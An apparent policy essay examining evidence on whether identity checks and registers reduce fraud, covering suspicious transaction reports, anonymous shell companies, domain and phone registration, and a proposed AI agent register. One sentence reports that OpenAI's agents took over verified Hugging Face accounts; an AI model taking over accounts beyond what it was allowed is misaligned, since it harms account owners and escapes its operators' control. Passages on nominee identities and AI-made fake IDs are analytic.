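If reports of suspicious transactions help, filing more of them should help more. *Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?* (Jensen, Hansen and Rose, 2025) tested this by comparing the reports filed in 28 EU countries between 2006 and 2014 with convictions for money laundering over the following years, up to 2016. Across countries and years, there were on average 231 reports and about one conviction per 100,000 people.

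Countries with more reports had more convictions, although countries with twice as many reports had less than twice as many convictions. But both were rising nearly everywhere. When the researchers compared each country with itself over time and adjusted for the common trend, they found no statistically significant relationship. Reports might achieve things other than convictions, and the data are a decade old. Still, reports per person more than tripled on average during the period, so the study should have had a good chance of detecting a sizeable effect.

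A 2011 model by the economist Előd Takáts could explain why it didn't. As Jensen and colleagues summarise it, banks that face heavy fines for filing too few reports will protect themselves by filing large numbers of poor ones. The authorities then receive more reports but learn less from them.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a bank has 100 very suspicious transactions that each have a 50% chance of being money laundering, and 10,000 slightly odd ones that each have a 0.5% chance. Each group has about 50 real cases. Writing a report costs $100, and the bank pays a $10,000 fine for every real case it doesn't report. The expected fine for not reporting a slightly odd transaction is 0.5% of $10,000, or $50. That is less than the cost of a report, so the bank reports only the 100 very suspicious transactions. If the police have time to investigate 100 reports, they find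 about 50 real cases.

Then the government raises the fine to $100,000. The expected fine for each slightly odd transaction is now $500, so the bank reports all 10,100 transactions. The reports include twice as many real cases as before, but the police can still investigate only 100 reports. If they pick at random, they find about one launderer.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that investigators pick reports at random, which real investigators don't do. If the bank flags its strongest suspicions, or the police have good software to rank the reports, much of the loss disappears. An investigator who already has a suspect can search all the reports by name, and the extra ones may help her. Excessive reporting mainly makes the reports less useful as a source of new leads. This fits the pattern in the United States, where investigators search the database in 94% of cases but few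 cases start from a report.

The other evidence for the model is suggestive. Jensen and colleagues cite research that Italian bankers probably cry wolf, and they have heard bank staff talk about "defensive reports". They also describe a comparison in which reports rose and convictions fell in the United States, while the opposite happened in the Netherlands. The researchers credited the more cooperative Dutch relationship between banks and the state. Two countries are too few to settle the matter, but the comparison suggests that a high volume of reports isn't necessary for convictions.

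Cheaper reporting would have the same effect as a bigger fine. If a report cost $10 instead of $100, the bank in the example would file all 10,100 even at the lower fine. McKinsey expects AI agents to raise productivity in this kind of compliance work by 200% to 2,000%, so reports may soon cost banks very little. Whether that helps depends on whether the authorities get equally good at sorting them.

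### Reports about agents

The same problem could easily arise at a marketplace that deals with AI agents. Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act would require large platforms to report suspected violations and refusals to the FTC. A platform's software could write such a report about every slightly odd order. If the FTC punished platforms for missed reports but never for useless ones, it would probably receive millions, and the report about the man with a thousand refund claims would be hard to find.

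A marketplace that suspects an agent can pause it and ask the provider about the problem. This works better for agents than for bank customers, because a bank must not tell a customer that it has reported him. The provider of the agent that kept ordering grinders might fix the loop in minutes without involving the FTC, as long as the register lists a contact who answers.

Colombia's experience suggests that a registration law may do little until somebody enforces it. If Congress passed the AI AGENT Act, providers could fill the register within weeks, but the FTC might then take years to deregister anyone. Until it did, an operator deciding whether to run a refund scam would care more about whether anyone had ever been caught than about the size of the register, even though thousands of entries would look like progress, much as a rising count of suspicious activity reports does. The operator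 could also move to a place with weaker rules, as the Caribbean launderers seem to have done, which for an agent may only mean using a different website.

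## Whether identity checks survive people who lie

A victim can use a register to find the man with the thousand refund claims only if he gave his real name, and he has good reason to lie. Banks have long had the same problem with shell companies, which do no real business but can own property and hold bank accounts. An investigator who follows stolen money to an anonymous shell company gets no further. In December 2009, a search of a plane in Bangkok found North Korean weapons bound for Iran. A New Zealand shell company had leased the plane, but there was no information about who controlled the company.

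Findley, Nielson and Sharman cite this case and others in *Global Shell Games* as reasons to test the rules. The FATF standard requires that the authorities be able to find out who really owns a company. Hardly any government registry recorded that at the time, so meeting the standard depended on whether the firms that set up companies asked their clients for identification. The researchers posed as clients to see whether the firms did, and an AI agent registry could use the same method.

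### Shopping for an anonymous company

They found 3,773 of these firms in 182 countries through web searches and sent them 7,466 emails from 21 invented consultants. Each consultant said he wanted a company in order to pay less tax, limit his liability and keep his business confidential, and asked what it would cost and which identity documents he would need.

The emails differed in how suspicious the consultant looked. In the control version, he came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway. In another, he came from a country known for corruption, such as Uzbekistan, and worked in government procurement. In a third, he was a citizen of a country associated with terrorism and worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Other versions offered to pay extra for confidentiality, or mentioned the rules and the penalties for breaking them. The researchers assigned the versions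 at random, so any differences in the answers were probably due to the wording.

In 48% of their replies, the firms did not ask for proper identification, meaning a certified copy of a government photo ID, and in 22% they asked for no identification at all. One firm told a consultant with the terrorism profile that it could form the company anonymously "for an extra $25".

The researchers also calculated how many firms a customer would have to email, on average, before one offered them a company without asking for ID. The number was about 25 in tax havens, 12 in developing countries and 8 in rich countries. Among American firms that replied, 41.5% asked for no documents, compared with 16.5% in the mainly non-American sample.

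Since poor countries did better than rich ones, the researchers conclude that the rules aren't expensive to enforce and that rich countries were unwilling to enforce them. Supervision seems to explain much of the difference. The United States and many other countries did not license these firms, while several places that did had near-perfect records. Tax havens had also come under heavy foreign pressure to tighten their rules. In *Anonymous shell companies*, Allred, Findley and colleagues found that firms in havens responded when an email mentioned international law.

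Elsewhere, telling firms about the rules made little difference, and neither did the threat of penalties from FATF. But when emails to American firms mentioned the IRS, the share that led to an offer without ID fell from 11.1% to 7.6%. The firms presumably knew that the IRS could punish them and had never heard from FATF.

### Whether suspicious customers got more scrutiny

Banks and company-formation firms are supposed to check risky customers more carefully. The table below shows the results from the mainly non-American sample, recalculated as shares of the firms' replies.

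| Customer | Emails that got a reply | Replies that asked for no ID | Replies that asked for certified ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk consultant | 55% | 16% | 34% |
| Corruption risk | 46% | 19% | 33% |
| Terrorist-financing risk | 42% | 13% | 37% |
| Offered to pay extra for confidentiality | 50% | 12% | 28% |

Suspicious customers got fewer replies, but the firms that did reply asked them for certified ID about as often as they asked anyone else. Findley and colleagues say the corruption profile made firms less likely to demand it. The share of all emails that led to a demand was indeed lower (15% against 19%), but mostly because fewer firms replied.

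If silence was a polite refusal, the rules work better than they appear to, so the researchers sent the firms that had ignored them an innocuous message asking only whether they were still in business. More than 90% ignored that too, so most of the silence had nothing to do with risk. However, the fall in the reply rate from 55% to 42% suggests that some firms chose not to answer a possible terrorist.

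The test probably makes the firms look worse than they are, because the researchers asked for offers but never bought a company. A firm that asks for no documents in its first email may still ask for them before it files the papers.

The researchers repeated the test in 2020 and 2021, after a decade of new laws on company ownership. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that offers without ID rose from 8.7% of emails to 10%, while replies that fully met the standard fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. Refusals also rose, from 10.5% to 14.5%. The second test used a different list of firms, so the decline in compliance may not be real, but the results show no clear improvement.

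### The banks

A shell company is much more useful with a bank account, and banks have far stricter supervision than the firms that sell companies. For the later test, the researchers registered a dozen real companies in places that banks should regard very differently, from New Zealand to the British Virgin Islands, Papua New Guinea and Pakistan, according to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021). They then asked 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediary firms to open accounts for these companies.

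The terrorism profile led to more refusals and fewer replies, but the banks otherwise treated the companies much alike. In *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) say that banks "only marginally differentiated" between high-risk and low-risk customers, if they did so at all. A company with revenue of $30 million got about the same response as one with $500,000, which suggests that the banks weren't knowingly taking risks for money. The researchers think banks may simply follow routines.

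The routine itself is more worrying than the fact that everyone got the same one. About a third of the replies that asked for identification didn't say it had to be the owner's. The emails came from a representative of the company, so his own passport might have been enough. The bank would then have carefully checked a genuine passport without identifying the owner.

An agent provider could easily make the same mistake with a business customer. An employee fills in the form, uploads her passport and passes the check, and the register then lists her as the person behind an agent that her boss controls. To avoid this, the provider has to find out who controls the agent, as well as who filled in the form.

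### What the UK register accepted, and what changed

Governments could themselves record who owns companies instead of relying on thousands of private firms. The UK tried this, but for years its company registry, Companies House, had no power to verify what people sent it. Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House’s identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026) mentions directors registered as Jesus Christ and Darth Vader, and Findley and colleagues add that the former gave Heaven as his country of residence.

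A plausible false name or a stranger's home address is much more dangerous than an obvious fake such as "Darth Vader", which is unlikely to fool anyone. Both seem to have been common. The registry gained powers against identity theft in March 2024. Between then and May 2026, it removed 145,000 company addresses, 115,000 addresses of company officers and 73,000 incorporation documents because it suspected that somebody had used them without consent.

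The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 also introduced compulsory identity verification, which began on 18 November 2025. A new company's directors must now verify their identity before it can be formed, and its beneficial owners must do so within 14 days. Existing directors had up to a year, depending on when their company's annual statement was due. People can verify through an online service that accepts, for example, a biometric passport or a UK driving licence, or through an authorised corporate service provider. These providers are the same type of firm that did badly in the email tests, so much of the checks' reliability depends on how well the authorities supervise them.

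*Millions of directors still unverified* (Geary, 2026) reports that by the end of June 2026, only 55% of directors and 42% of beneficial owners had told the registry that they had verified their identity. Most of the rest seem to have done so in the next few months. *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (Salvador, 2026) reports that by 11 November, 88.1% of companies had met the requirements tied to their annual statement.

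Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reports that the checks have led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data, or about one for every 160 verified appointments. These corrections make the register more accurate, but they don't show that fraud has fallen. Many may have just fixed misspellings and wrong birth dates. Measuring the effect on fraud would require comparing how often new companies turned up in fraud cases before and after November 2025, and it is too early to do that.

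The first prosecutions also provide little evidence about criminals. In September a court fined three directors between £80 and £307, plus costs, according to The Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026). Two had verified their identities months late. The third had verified his own on time but had let one of the other two keep acting as a director. None of them was pretending to be somebody else, and the authorities knew where to find all three.

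Spotlight on Corruption points out that the check does not yet cover limited partnerships or companies that act as directors of other companies, and that the government has set no date for including them. Somebody who wants to stay anonymous will presumably choose one of these forms.

Verification may still help indirectly. Once nearly every honest company has complied, the registry has far fewer companies to investigate. The same could happen with AI agents if registration were easy enough that honest operators had no reason to delay. But anyone who had registered through somebody else wouldn't be among those left to investigate.

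### The American register that lost its companies

The United States went in the opposite direction. The Corporate Transparency Act, which became law in January 2021, required companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) explains that reporting began in January 2024 and covered tens of millions of companies and similar entities. An interim rule in March 2025 exempted every company formed in the United States, and a final rule made the exemption permanent in August 2026.

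Only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in the United States still have to report, and only about their foreign owners. FinCEN will also delete the information Americans have already given it. According to Reuters' *Trump administration finalizes ownership reporting exemption for US firms* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said this would relieve "millions of law-abiding business owners" without compromising national security.

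The exemption does relieve small firms, but it depends on where a company was formed, which anyone can choose. A foreign fraudster can form a company in Delaware and report nothing, because the company counts as domestic. If an agent register exempted domestic operators, he could run his agents through the same company.

### Two studies of anonymous home buyers

The United States had also tried a narrower identity check in early 2016, when FinCEN ordered title insurers to identify the people behind companies that bought expensive homes in Manhattan and Miami without a mortgage. If many of those buyers were trying to hide their identities, such purchases should have fallen.

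*Anonymous Capital Flows and U.S. Housing Markets* (Hundtofte and Rantala, 2018) found that companies' all-cash home purchases fell by about 70% after the US Treasury began requiring title insurers in some counties to identify the companies' owners. *The impact of beneficial ownership transparency on illicit purchases of U.S. property* (Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi, 2022) studied the same programme and found no detectable effect.

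The second result seems more credible, partly because that study could use later data. The earlier study relied on the first few places covered by the orders and a short period after they began. In such a small sample, a slump in Miami's luxury market or a change in how property records label corporate buyers could look like an effect of the policy. FinCEN later extended the orders to more cities, so Collin and colleagues could compare places that came under them at different times.

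The terms of the first orders also make a 70% fall hard to believe. They applied only if the buyer paid at least partly in cash or with something like a cashier's cheque. They did not cover wire transfers until 2017, so before then a buyer who wanted to stay anonymous could have wired the money. Some buyers may have misunderstood the orders or been scared off by the publicity, but it would be surprising if most had.

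Finding no effect doesn't prove that criminals ignored the orders. Perhaps few of the buyers were criminals, and the rest didn't mind giving their names. Or perhaps the criminals named somebody else and assumed nobody would check.

### Hiring somebody else's name

A nominee lends his name to a role that somebody else controls. He passes every identity check because he is who he claims to be. Using nominees is often legal, and many firms that sell companies offer nominee directors as a standard service. One nominee may be a director of hundreds of companies without knowing what any of them does.

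There is little good data on what nominees charge. One American in the shell-company test told the customer with the terrorism profile that he would need somebody in Florida to put their name on the company, and added, "I wouldn't consider it for less than $5,000 a month." Most nominees probably charge much less, since few of their customers appear to be linked to terrorism.

A nominee in an agent register might be a student who registers as an operator and gives the login details to a stranger. Money mules do much the same when they let criminals move money through bank accounts in the mules' names, sometimes for a fee and sometimes because they believe they have a real job processing payments. As Chan and colleagues expected, a shop that depends on its agents may be reluctant to lend out an ID, but a student who never planned to run an agent has no reputation as an operator to protect.

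Suppose the refund scammer can rent a registered identity for $200. If shops stop accepting it after three false claims of $74 each, he takes $222 and keeps only $22 after rent. If he makes all thousand claims before shops stop accepting it, he takes $74,000, and even at the Floridian's price of $5,000 he would keep $69,000. So limiting what he can do with each identity before somebody notices would help much more than a stricter check that makes identities more expensive.

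The number of identities he needs also depends on how many agents each person may register. Under Estonia's limit of one agent per person, he would have to recruit a thousand people to register a thousand agents, and some of those people would probably reveal the scheme. If one operator can register any number of agents, he needs to recruit only one student.

### Stolen names and forged documents

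A thief can open an account with stolen personal details, or take over one that somebody has already verified, without the owner's cooperation. OpenAI's agents took over verified accounts at Hugging Face. A better check at sign-up would not have stopped them, because the real owners had already passed verification. A quick way to report and cancel a stolen login would help more.

Opening an account in a false name usually requires an identity document, and AI has made convincing images of such documents very cheap. In February 2024 the news site 404 Media reported on OnlyFake, which sold images of fake IDs for $15 and said it made them with neural networks. The reporter used one to pass the identity check at OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange. In November 2024 FinCEN warned banks that criminals were using generative AI to alter or create identity documents, and that some had opened accounts with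 them. Image models have improved a lot since then. Nobody seems to have published a reliable estimate of how many such documents pass identity checks.

Checking an uploaded photograph therefore seems a poor basis for an agent register, especially as agents could fill in the applications themselves. A biometric passport is much harder to fake because its chip holds data signed by the issuing country, and an image generator can't produce that signature. The registry would have to read the chip and compare the photograph on it with the applicant's face, though a convincing fake video might pass that comparison. The registry would also need another method for people without such a passport. The student could pass all these checks with his own passport.

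## What happened when other online services required identity

Domain names and phone numbers are closer to AI agents than bank accounts are in how easily they can be used in bulk. A short script can register a thousand web addresses or place a million phone calls, but few people could open a thousand bank accounts in an afternoon. Domain names and phone numbers also leave public traces, so researchers have sometimes been able to see where abuse moved after the rules were tightened.

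### Spammers leave China for Russia

For much of 2007 and 2008, anyone could register a web address ending in .cn for one yuan, about 10 to 15 US cents, with very little paperwork. Spammers bought these addresses in bulk and abandoned each one once spam filters started blocking it. Gary Warner, a computer forensics researcher quoted by Krebs on Security (2010), said one person would typically register hundreds or thousands of spam domains a day.

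On 14 December 2009, CNNIC, which runs .cn, began requiring applicants to submit a paper form with a photocopy of their identification, according to eWeek's *Russian Spam Domains Increase After China Tightens Domain Registration Rules*. CNNIC also restricted registrations by individuals and by customers of foreign registrars, the companies that sell domain names. The lowest price rose to 69 yuan, about $10.

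Liu, Levchenko and colleagues (2011), in *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention*, took a random sample of 1,000 domains advertised in spam that winter and looked up their registration dates. Spammers had stopped registering .cn domains almost immediately. By mid-January they were registering about as many domains under Russia's .ru as they previously had under .cn. They took another six weeks to use up their old .cn domains, which still worked, and then switched to .ru within a week. The total volume of spam didn't change.

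CNNIC had solved its own problem, but people who received spam were no better off. The higher price alone might have driven the spammers out, so how much the identity check contributed is also unclear. Liu and colleagues conclude mainly that spammers are sensitive to price. Some of the fall came before CNNIC announced the change, perhaps because a few spammers had heard about it early.

Russia is a rough comparison. From April 2010 it also required a copy of a passport or company papers to register a .ru domain, and Krebs on Security wrote that the spammers would probably move again. But in August, a third of the different domains that the security firm M86 saw in spam still ended in .ru. The photocopy requirement evidently didn't drive spammers away by itself, though more might have used .ru without it.

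Liu and colleagues also studied a crackdown that relied on revocation. In September 2010 eNom, one of the largest registrars, agreed to shut down illegal online pharmacies identified by LegitScript, a company that checks such sites. eNom suspended 825 of its 1,223 pharmacy domains in the study's sample. Another 151 moved to other registrars, 100 of them to the same one within three days. Suspension cost the spammers more than the Chinese rule did, because it destroyed addresses they had already paid for and advertised. But only 9% of the pharmacy domains in the sample were with eNom. Revocation could also come too late, since spammers used many of their domains for less than a week, and the man with a thousand refund claims would need his agents for only four minutes.

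### Denmark closes its fake shops

Denmark has the largest measured drop. In November 2017 DIFO, the organisation responsible for addresses ending in .dk, found 3,075 active web shops that were probably scams, or 6.73% of all .dk web shops. It then began checking the people behind them. DIFO's *Significantly fewer scam web shops in the .dk zone* (2018) reports that the number had fallen to 475 by the end of March 2018. Its *More than 3000 suspected scam web shops closed down* reports that about 50 remained, or 0.12%, after DIFO tightened its checks on foreigners.

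The check was much stricter than asking for a photocopy. According to Punktum dk, the current registry, Danes log in with their national digital identity, and the registry looks them up in the state's population or company register. It assesses foreigners for risk and asks the riskier ones for documents. DIFO closed the domains of people who couldn't or wouldn't prove their identity, including existing customers, so scammers couldn't keep using old domains as they had in China.

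The evidence is only a before-and-after comparison, from a study that DIFO commissioned of its own policy. But a 98% fall in a type of fraud that had been growing is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so the check probably removed most fake shops from .dk.

DIFO's figures don't show whether Danes lost less money to fake shops, since a shop can also sell counterfeit trainers from a .com address. Punktum dk's *Rapport om sikkerhed på .dk* says that only 7 of more than 3,500 domains on the telecom industry's block lists ended in .dk. The registry presents this as proof of high security, which is fair, but it also means that people who wanted to cheat Danes had thousands of other addresses to use. Some were probably easy to get. Verbraucherzentrale, a German consumer organisation, compared six European registration processes and found that Denmark made it hardest to register a fake shop, while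 the registry for Germany's .de didn't check identity at all.

### Where phishers buy their domains

*INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025) compared registrars and domain endings instead of following one over time. The study, funded by ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, counted phishing domains that criminals registered between August 2023 and January 2024. Its statistical model estimates how the count varied with each feature of a registrar, holding the other measured features constant.

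Registrars that confirmed a customer's email address or phone number before the sale had 70% fewer malicious domains, and restrictions on who could register were associated with 63% fewer. Registrars that let software register domains or create accounts automatically had about five times as many malicious domains as those that didn't. Each dollar of discount was associated with 49% more.

ICANN (2025) says these findings show that automation and a lack of identity verification "significantly increase" abuse, but the study can't establish that. In the same model, free security certificates are associated with 81% fewer malicious domains, even though a free certificate would, if anything, help a phisher make a site look genuine. Registrars that give away certificates are probably more careful in other ways, and registrars that check phone numbers may be too.

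Even with better statistics about registrars, the study would only measure where phishers buy domains. A registrar could have 70% fewer phishing domains because phishers went to a competitor, and they have plenty to choose from. Rose and Aaron (2026) told ICANN in June that bad actors may have registered close to 16.8 million domains in the previous year, a fifth of all those created.

The finding about automation would be a problem for an agent register, because both the refund scammer and operators who start hundreds of agents will want software to do the registering.

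### Signed phone calls

The American rules against robocalls, automated calls that play a recorded or artificial voice, are the closest existing parallel to credentials for agents. Callers can easily spoof their number, making a false one appear on the recipient's screen. Under the STIR/SHAKEN standards, the caller's phone company signs each call cryptographically, and the recipient's phone company checks the signature. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, began enforcing the standards in June 2021.

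The signature includes a grade. An A means that the phone company knows its customer and knows that the customer is allowed to use the number. A B means that it knows the customer but can't confirm their right to use the number, and a C means that it can't confirm either.

The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) explains that phone companies must also file a plan against illegal calls in a register, the Robocall Mitigation Database, and that other companies may accept calls only from those that have filed. This rule is stricter than Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act, which would let a platform admit an unregistered agent.

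The number of robocalls barely changed. Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing* gives annual totals of about 50 to 55 billion for the past five years, including 52.8 billion in 2024 and 52.5 billion in 2025. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) puts the total for the twelve months to June 2026 lower, at 48.7 billion. That may be the start of a decline, but it came five years after the rule. These totals also include wanted calls, such as school closure announcements. *Robocalls* (Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues, 2026) cites a narrower count that averaged 2.56 billion a month in 2025, the highest since 2019.

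Judging by complaints, the signatures may have reduced spoofing in particular. According to the FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025), complaints about misleading caller ID fell 46%, from 53,763 in 2020 to 29,180 in 2024. Complaints about calls to people on the Do Not Call list fell by only 21%, and those about recorded or automated calls and junk faxes by 14%. One would expect this pattern if some callers had switched from fake numbers to real ones. But people may also have become less likely to complain, and we don't know how many complaints there would have been without the rule.

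Altwlkany and colleagues, who work for the communications company Infobip, say that the scheme has "frankly, not been effective". It can't fully authenticate calls that come from abroad or pass through older phone equipment, and robocallers have adapted by using those routes. TNS (2025), a company that sells call-screening services, found that 84% of calls between the largest American carriers were signed in the first half of 2025, compared with 21% of calls from smaller ones. In August 2026, only 54.8% of calls still had a signature when they arrived, the highest share TransNexus had recorded, according to its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026).

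The recipient's phone company can therefore infer very little from a missing signature. If it blocked every unsigned call, it would block almost half of all calls. An airline that refused agents without credentials would have the same problem until most honest customers' agents had credentials.

The grades do contain some information. TransNexus classed 1.6% of calls with an A as robocalls, against 7.8% of those with a C. But it also found that the ten companies with the highest share of robocalls among the calls they signed gave 71% of their calls an A. A phone company grades its own paying customers, so a careless or dishonest company can give them the top grade.

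**Removing companies from the register.** In December 2024 the FCC moved to remove more than 2,000 companies from the database for deficient filings. In August 2025 it removed almost 1,400, or 13.7% of all filings according to TransNexus' *FCC removes over 1,200 more deficient RMDs* (2025). Other companies then had two business days to stop accepting calls from the removed companies.

But few of the companies on the December list seem to have been signing calls. STI-GA (2026), the industry body that governs the scheme, could match only 52 of them to companies that might hold the token needed to get signing certificates. By the end of 2025, only seven had lost their tokens because of the deletions. Some had a second filing under an affiliate's name, and others quickly filed again. That year, 99 companies lost their tokens for not paying their fees. The threat of removal may still have improved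 some companies' behaviour, but the FCC stopped far fewer callers than the number of deleted entries suggests.

STI-GA says that signatures make it faster to trace a call to the company that started it. But tracing deters people only if it leads to a penalty. In 2024 the FCC imposed one fine under its robocall laws, a $6 million penalty against Steve Kramer, who had sent New Hampshire voters a message in an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice. Kramer didn't pay, and the FCC referred the case to the Justice Department. Neither agency collected any fines under those laws that year.

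The FCC now wants tougher rules. In May 2026 it proposed cutting off companies that enable illegal calls, setting conditions for an A-level attestation, and ending exemptions for some networks. Earlier that spring, it asked what identification phone companies should collect from customers. The existing rule requires companies to know their customers but largely lets them decide how. So for five years the United States had a register of phone companies and a signature on many calls, but no detailed rule on how to check the caller.

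### SIM cards

Many countries require people to show identification when they buy a prepaid SIM card. There is little evidence that this reduces crime. GSMA's *Mandatory Registration of Prepaid SIM Users* (2013) and *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIM cards* (2016) both found none. GSMA isn't neutral, because it represents mobile operators, which have to pay for the checks. But supporters of registration seem not to have produced a convincing study either, though they have had many years and an incentive to do so.

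Mexico introduced a mobile phone registry in 2009 and repealed it three years later, after a review found that it hadn't helped to prevent or prosecute crime. According to GSMA, the United Kingdom, the Czech Republic, Romania and New Zealand had considered registration by 2013 and decided against it. Mexico has since tried again. *Mexico's New Mobile Numbering Registry* (González, 2026) describes a rule that ties every mobile number to a verified person or company and is meant to reduce extortion and fraud.

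The Philippines passed a SIM card registration law in October 2022. Police had recorded over 4,000 offences involving SIM cards in the first nine months of that year, according to the Inquirer's *PNP* (2022). An opinion article, *SIM card registration* (2023), gives 4,104 for the first six months of 2023, about 50% more per month. The increase doesn't show that registration caused crime, because many people hadn't registered yet and the police may have counted different offences in the two periods. The opinion article also mentions a senator's concern about a black market in registered SIM cards.

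Scam texts in the Philippines had fallen by 2025, according to a broadcaster's report cited by Altwlkany and colleagues, but scam calls rose by 78% in the third quarter. Scammers may have moved from texts to calls, but better text filtering by telephone companies could explain that move, so it would be a mistake to attribute either change to the register.

### Real names for comments in South Korea

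From July 2007, large South Korean websites had to verify the identity of anyone who wanted to post a comment. They usually did this with the resident registration number that the state gives every citizen. People could still post under a nickname, but the police could find out who they were. The rule at first covered sites with more than 300,000 daily visitors, and from 2009 those with more than 100,000.

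The Korea Communications Commission, the regulator, classed 13.9% of comments as malicious in 2007 and 13.0% in 2008, a very small drop given that the rule covered most of the country's major sites. Daegon Cho and Alessandro Acquisti, then at Carnegie Mellon University, found a larger fall in abusive language overall, but mostly among people who seldom commented. The heaviest commenters barely changed. Perhaps they didn't fear being identified because they didn't think their comments were shameful or illegal.

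Some of the speech moved to places that didn't require identity. In 2009 Google switched off comments and uploads on the Korean version of YouTube to avoid verifying users' identities, but Koreans could still post by choosing a different country in the settings.

Websites also accumulated large collections of identity data. In July 2011, hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users, in a country of about 50 million people, from SK Communications, which ran the social network Cyworld and the web portal Nate. In August 2012, South Korea's Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the rule. The judges found no clear evidence that illegal posts had decreased, and noted that users had gone to foreign sites while Korean sites bore the burden.

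### Android developers

Under a plan Google announced in August 2025, most Android phones will install an app only if its developer has verified their identity with Google, even when the app comes from outside Google's app store. Verification opened to all developers in March 2026, and Google set enforcement to begin in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand in September 2026. Other countries are due to follow from 2027.

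Enforcement is unusually strong because the phone itself blocks unverified apps, whichever website they came from. Google has promised to let experienced users bypass the block, but scammers who already call victims and guide them through installing malware will presumably try to guide them through the bypass too.

Even if Google has kept to its timetable, enforcement has been running for only about three months in four countries, too short a time to compare malware infections before and after. To support the plan, Google said it had found over 50 times more malware in apps from the wider internet than in those from Google Play, where developers already had to verify their identity. But Google also scans and reviews apps in Google Play, so the gap can't be attributed to identity checks. The staggered start could provide much better evidence. If infections fell in Brazil and Thailand but not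 in similar countries where enforcement hadn't begun, that would be a good reason to think the checks reduce malware.

### Registers that let any agent in

A few registers for AI agents already exist, but they don't verify who is behind an entry. ERC-8004, a standard for the Ethereum blockchain, gives each agent a unique token that points to a file with its name, its services and how to reach it. Anyone can register an agent by paying the network's transaction fee. ERC-8004 warns that it can't guarantee that an agent has the abilities it advertises, and that someone could create many fake agents to praise one another. The number of entries therefore gives little idea of how many working agents exist, and even less of how many people run them.

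Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, shows that registered agents can far outnumber the people who own them. Within days the site claimed that 1.5 million agents had registered. The security firm Wiz then found that Moltbook had left its database open, and counted only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. Moltbook didn't limit how fast anyone could create accounts, and Gal Nagli, a researcher at Wiz, said he had used a single agent to register 500,000 of them. Wiz added that Moltbook couldn't tell whether an account belonged to an AI or to a person running a script.

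Neither system was meant to reduce crime, so it would be unfair to judge them on that. But they show what a register of agents looks like when entries are easy to make and nobody checks them.

### Why Denmark's check worked better than most

| Rule | Who could refuse | Change where the rule applied | Abuse elsewhere | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperwork and higher price for .cn, 2009 | One registry | New spam domains almost stopped | Moved to .ru; total spam unchanged | Before and after, alongside other domain endings |
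| Identity check for .dk, 2017 | One registry | Suspected scam shops fell from 3,075 to about 50 | Not measured | Before and after only |
| Email or phone checks by registrars | Each registrar | 70% fewer phishing domains than without checks | Not measured | Comparison between registrars |
| Signed calls in the US, 2021 | Every phone company | Spoofing complaints fell 46% from 2020 to 2024; robocalls stayed level until 2025 | More use of foreign and older routes | Before and after only |
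| SIM registration in the Philippines, 2022 | Mobile operators | Recorded offences rose | Scam calls rose in 2025 as texts fell | Before and after only, perhaps with different definitions |
| Real names in South Korea, 2007 | Large websites | Malicious comments fell from 13.9% to 13.0% | Some users went to foreign sites | Mainly before and after |

The two sharpest drops both happened where one organisation controlled all access. Only the Danish registry can issue a .dk address, whereas a robocaller rejected by one American phone company can try more than a thousand others. Agents would fall somewhere in between, because a single marketplace can keep them out completely but can't make other marketplaces do the same.

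Mobile operators also control who gets a SIM card, so controlling access isn't enough. It also seems to matter whether anyone can see the abuse and link it to the registered person while it is still going on. A fake web shop has to stay open and attract customers, so the registry can find it, look up the owner and close it. A scam call lasts a few minutes, and the person who registered the SIM card may have sold it months earlier. An agent that runs a fake shop would be fairly easy to deal with the Danish way, while one that makes a single false refund claim and disappears is more like the scam call.

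The Danish registry also compared names with state records, while an American phone company could grade its own customers. Estonia's agent code, which starts from a state identity, is closer to the Danish model, and self-attestation under the AI AGENT Act is closer to the American one.

None of these cases shows that an identity rule reduced the total amount of harm. The one study that tracked where the abuse went, in China, found that all of it had moved elsewhere. Nobody seems to have checked whether the same thing happened in Denmark. If a large marketplace began to require credentials from agents, it might well report a fall in false refund claims as steep as Denmark's. To learn whether the scammers had given up or moved, someone would have to ask the shops that didn't require credentials.

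## What identity rules cost and whom they shut out

A marketplace that required credentials from agents would turn away some honest customers, and the rest would pay for the checks, directly or indirectly. Banks have long experience with both problems, but most of the commonly quoted figures for their compliance spending come from companies that sell compliance products to banks.

### What banks spend

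The best-known estimate of what financial crime compliance costs worldwide is $206.1 billion a year. It comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions (2023), which sells identity checks and screening tools, and is based on a survey of 1,181 compliance professionals. Forrester Consulting's *True Cost Of Financial Crime Compliance Study, 2023* (2023), which LexisNexis commissioned, reports the North American figure from the same survey as $61 billion.

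To get that number, Forrester Consulting took the average cost that 160 respondents reported and multiplied it by the number of financial institutions. But 62% of the respondents worked at institutions with at least $10 billion in assets, and none worked at one with less than $100 million. The United States has thousands of small banks and credit unions. Forrester's note on its method doesn't mention adjusting for size. Unless it did, the total is probably much too high.

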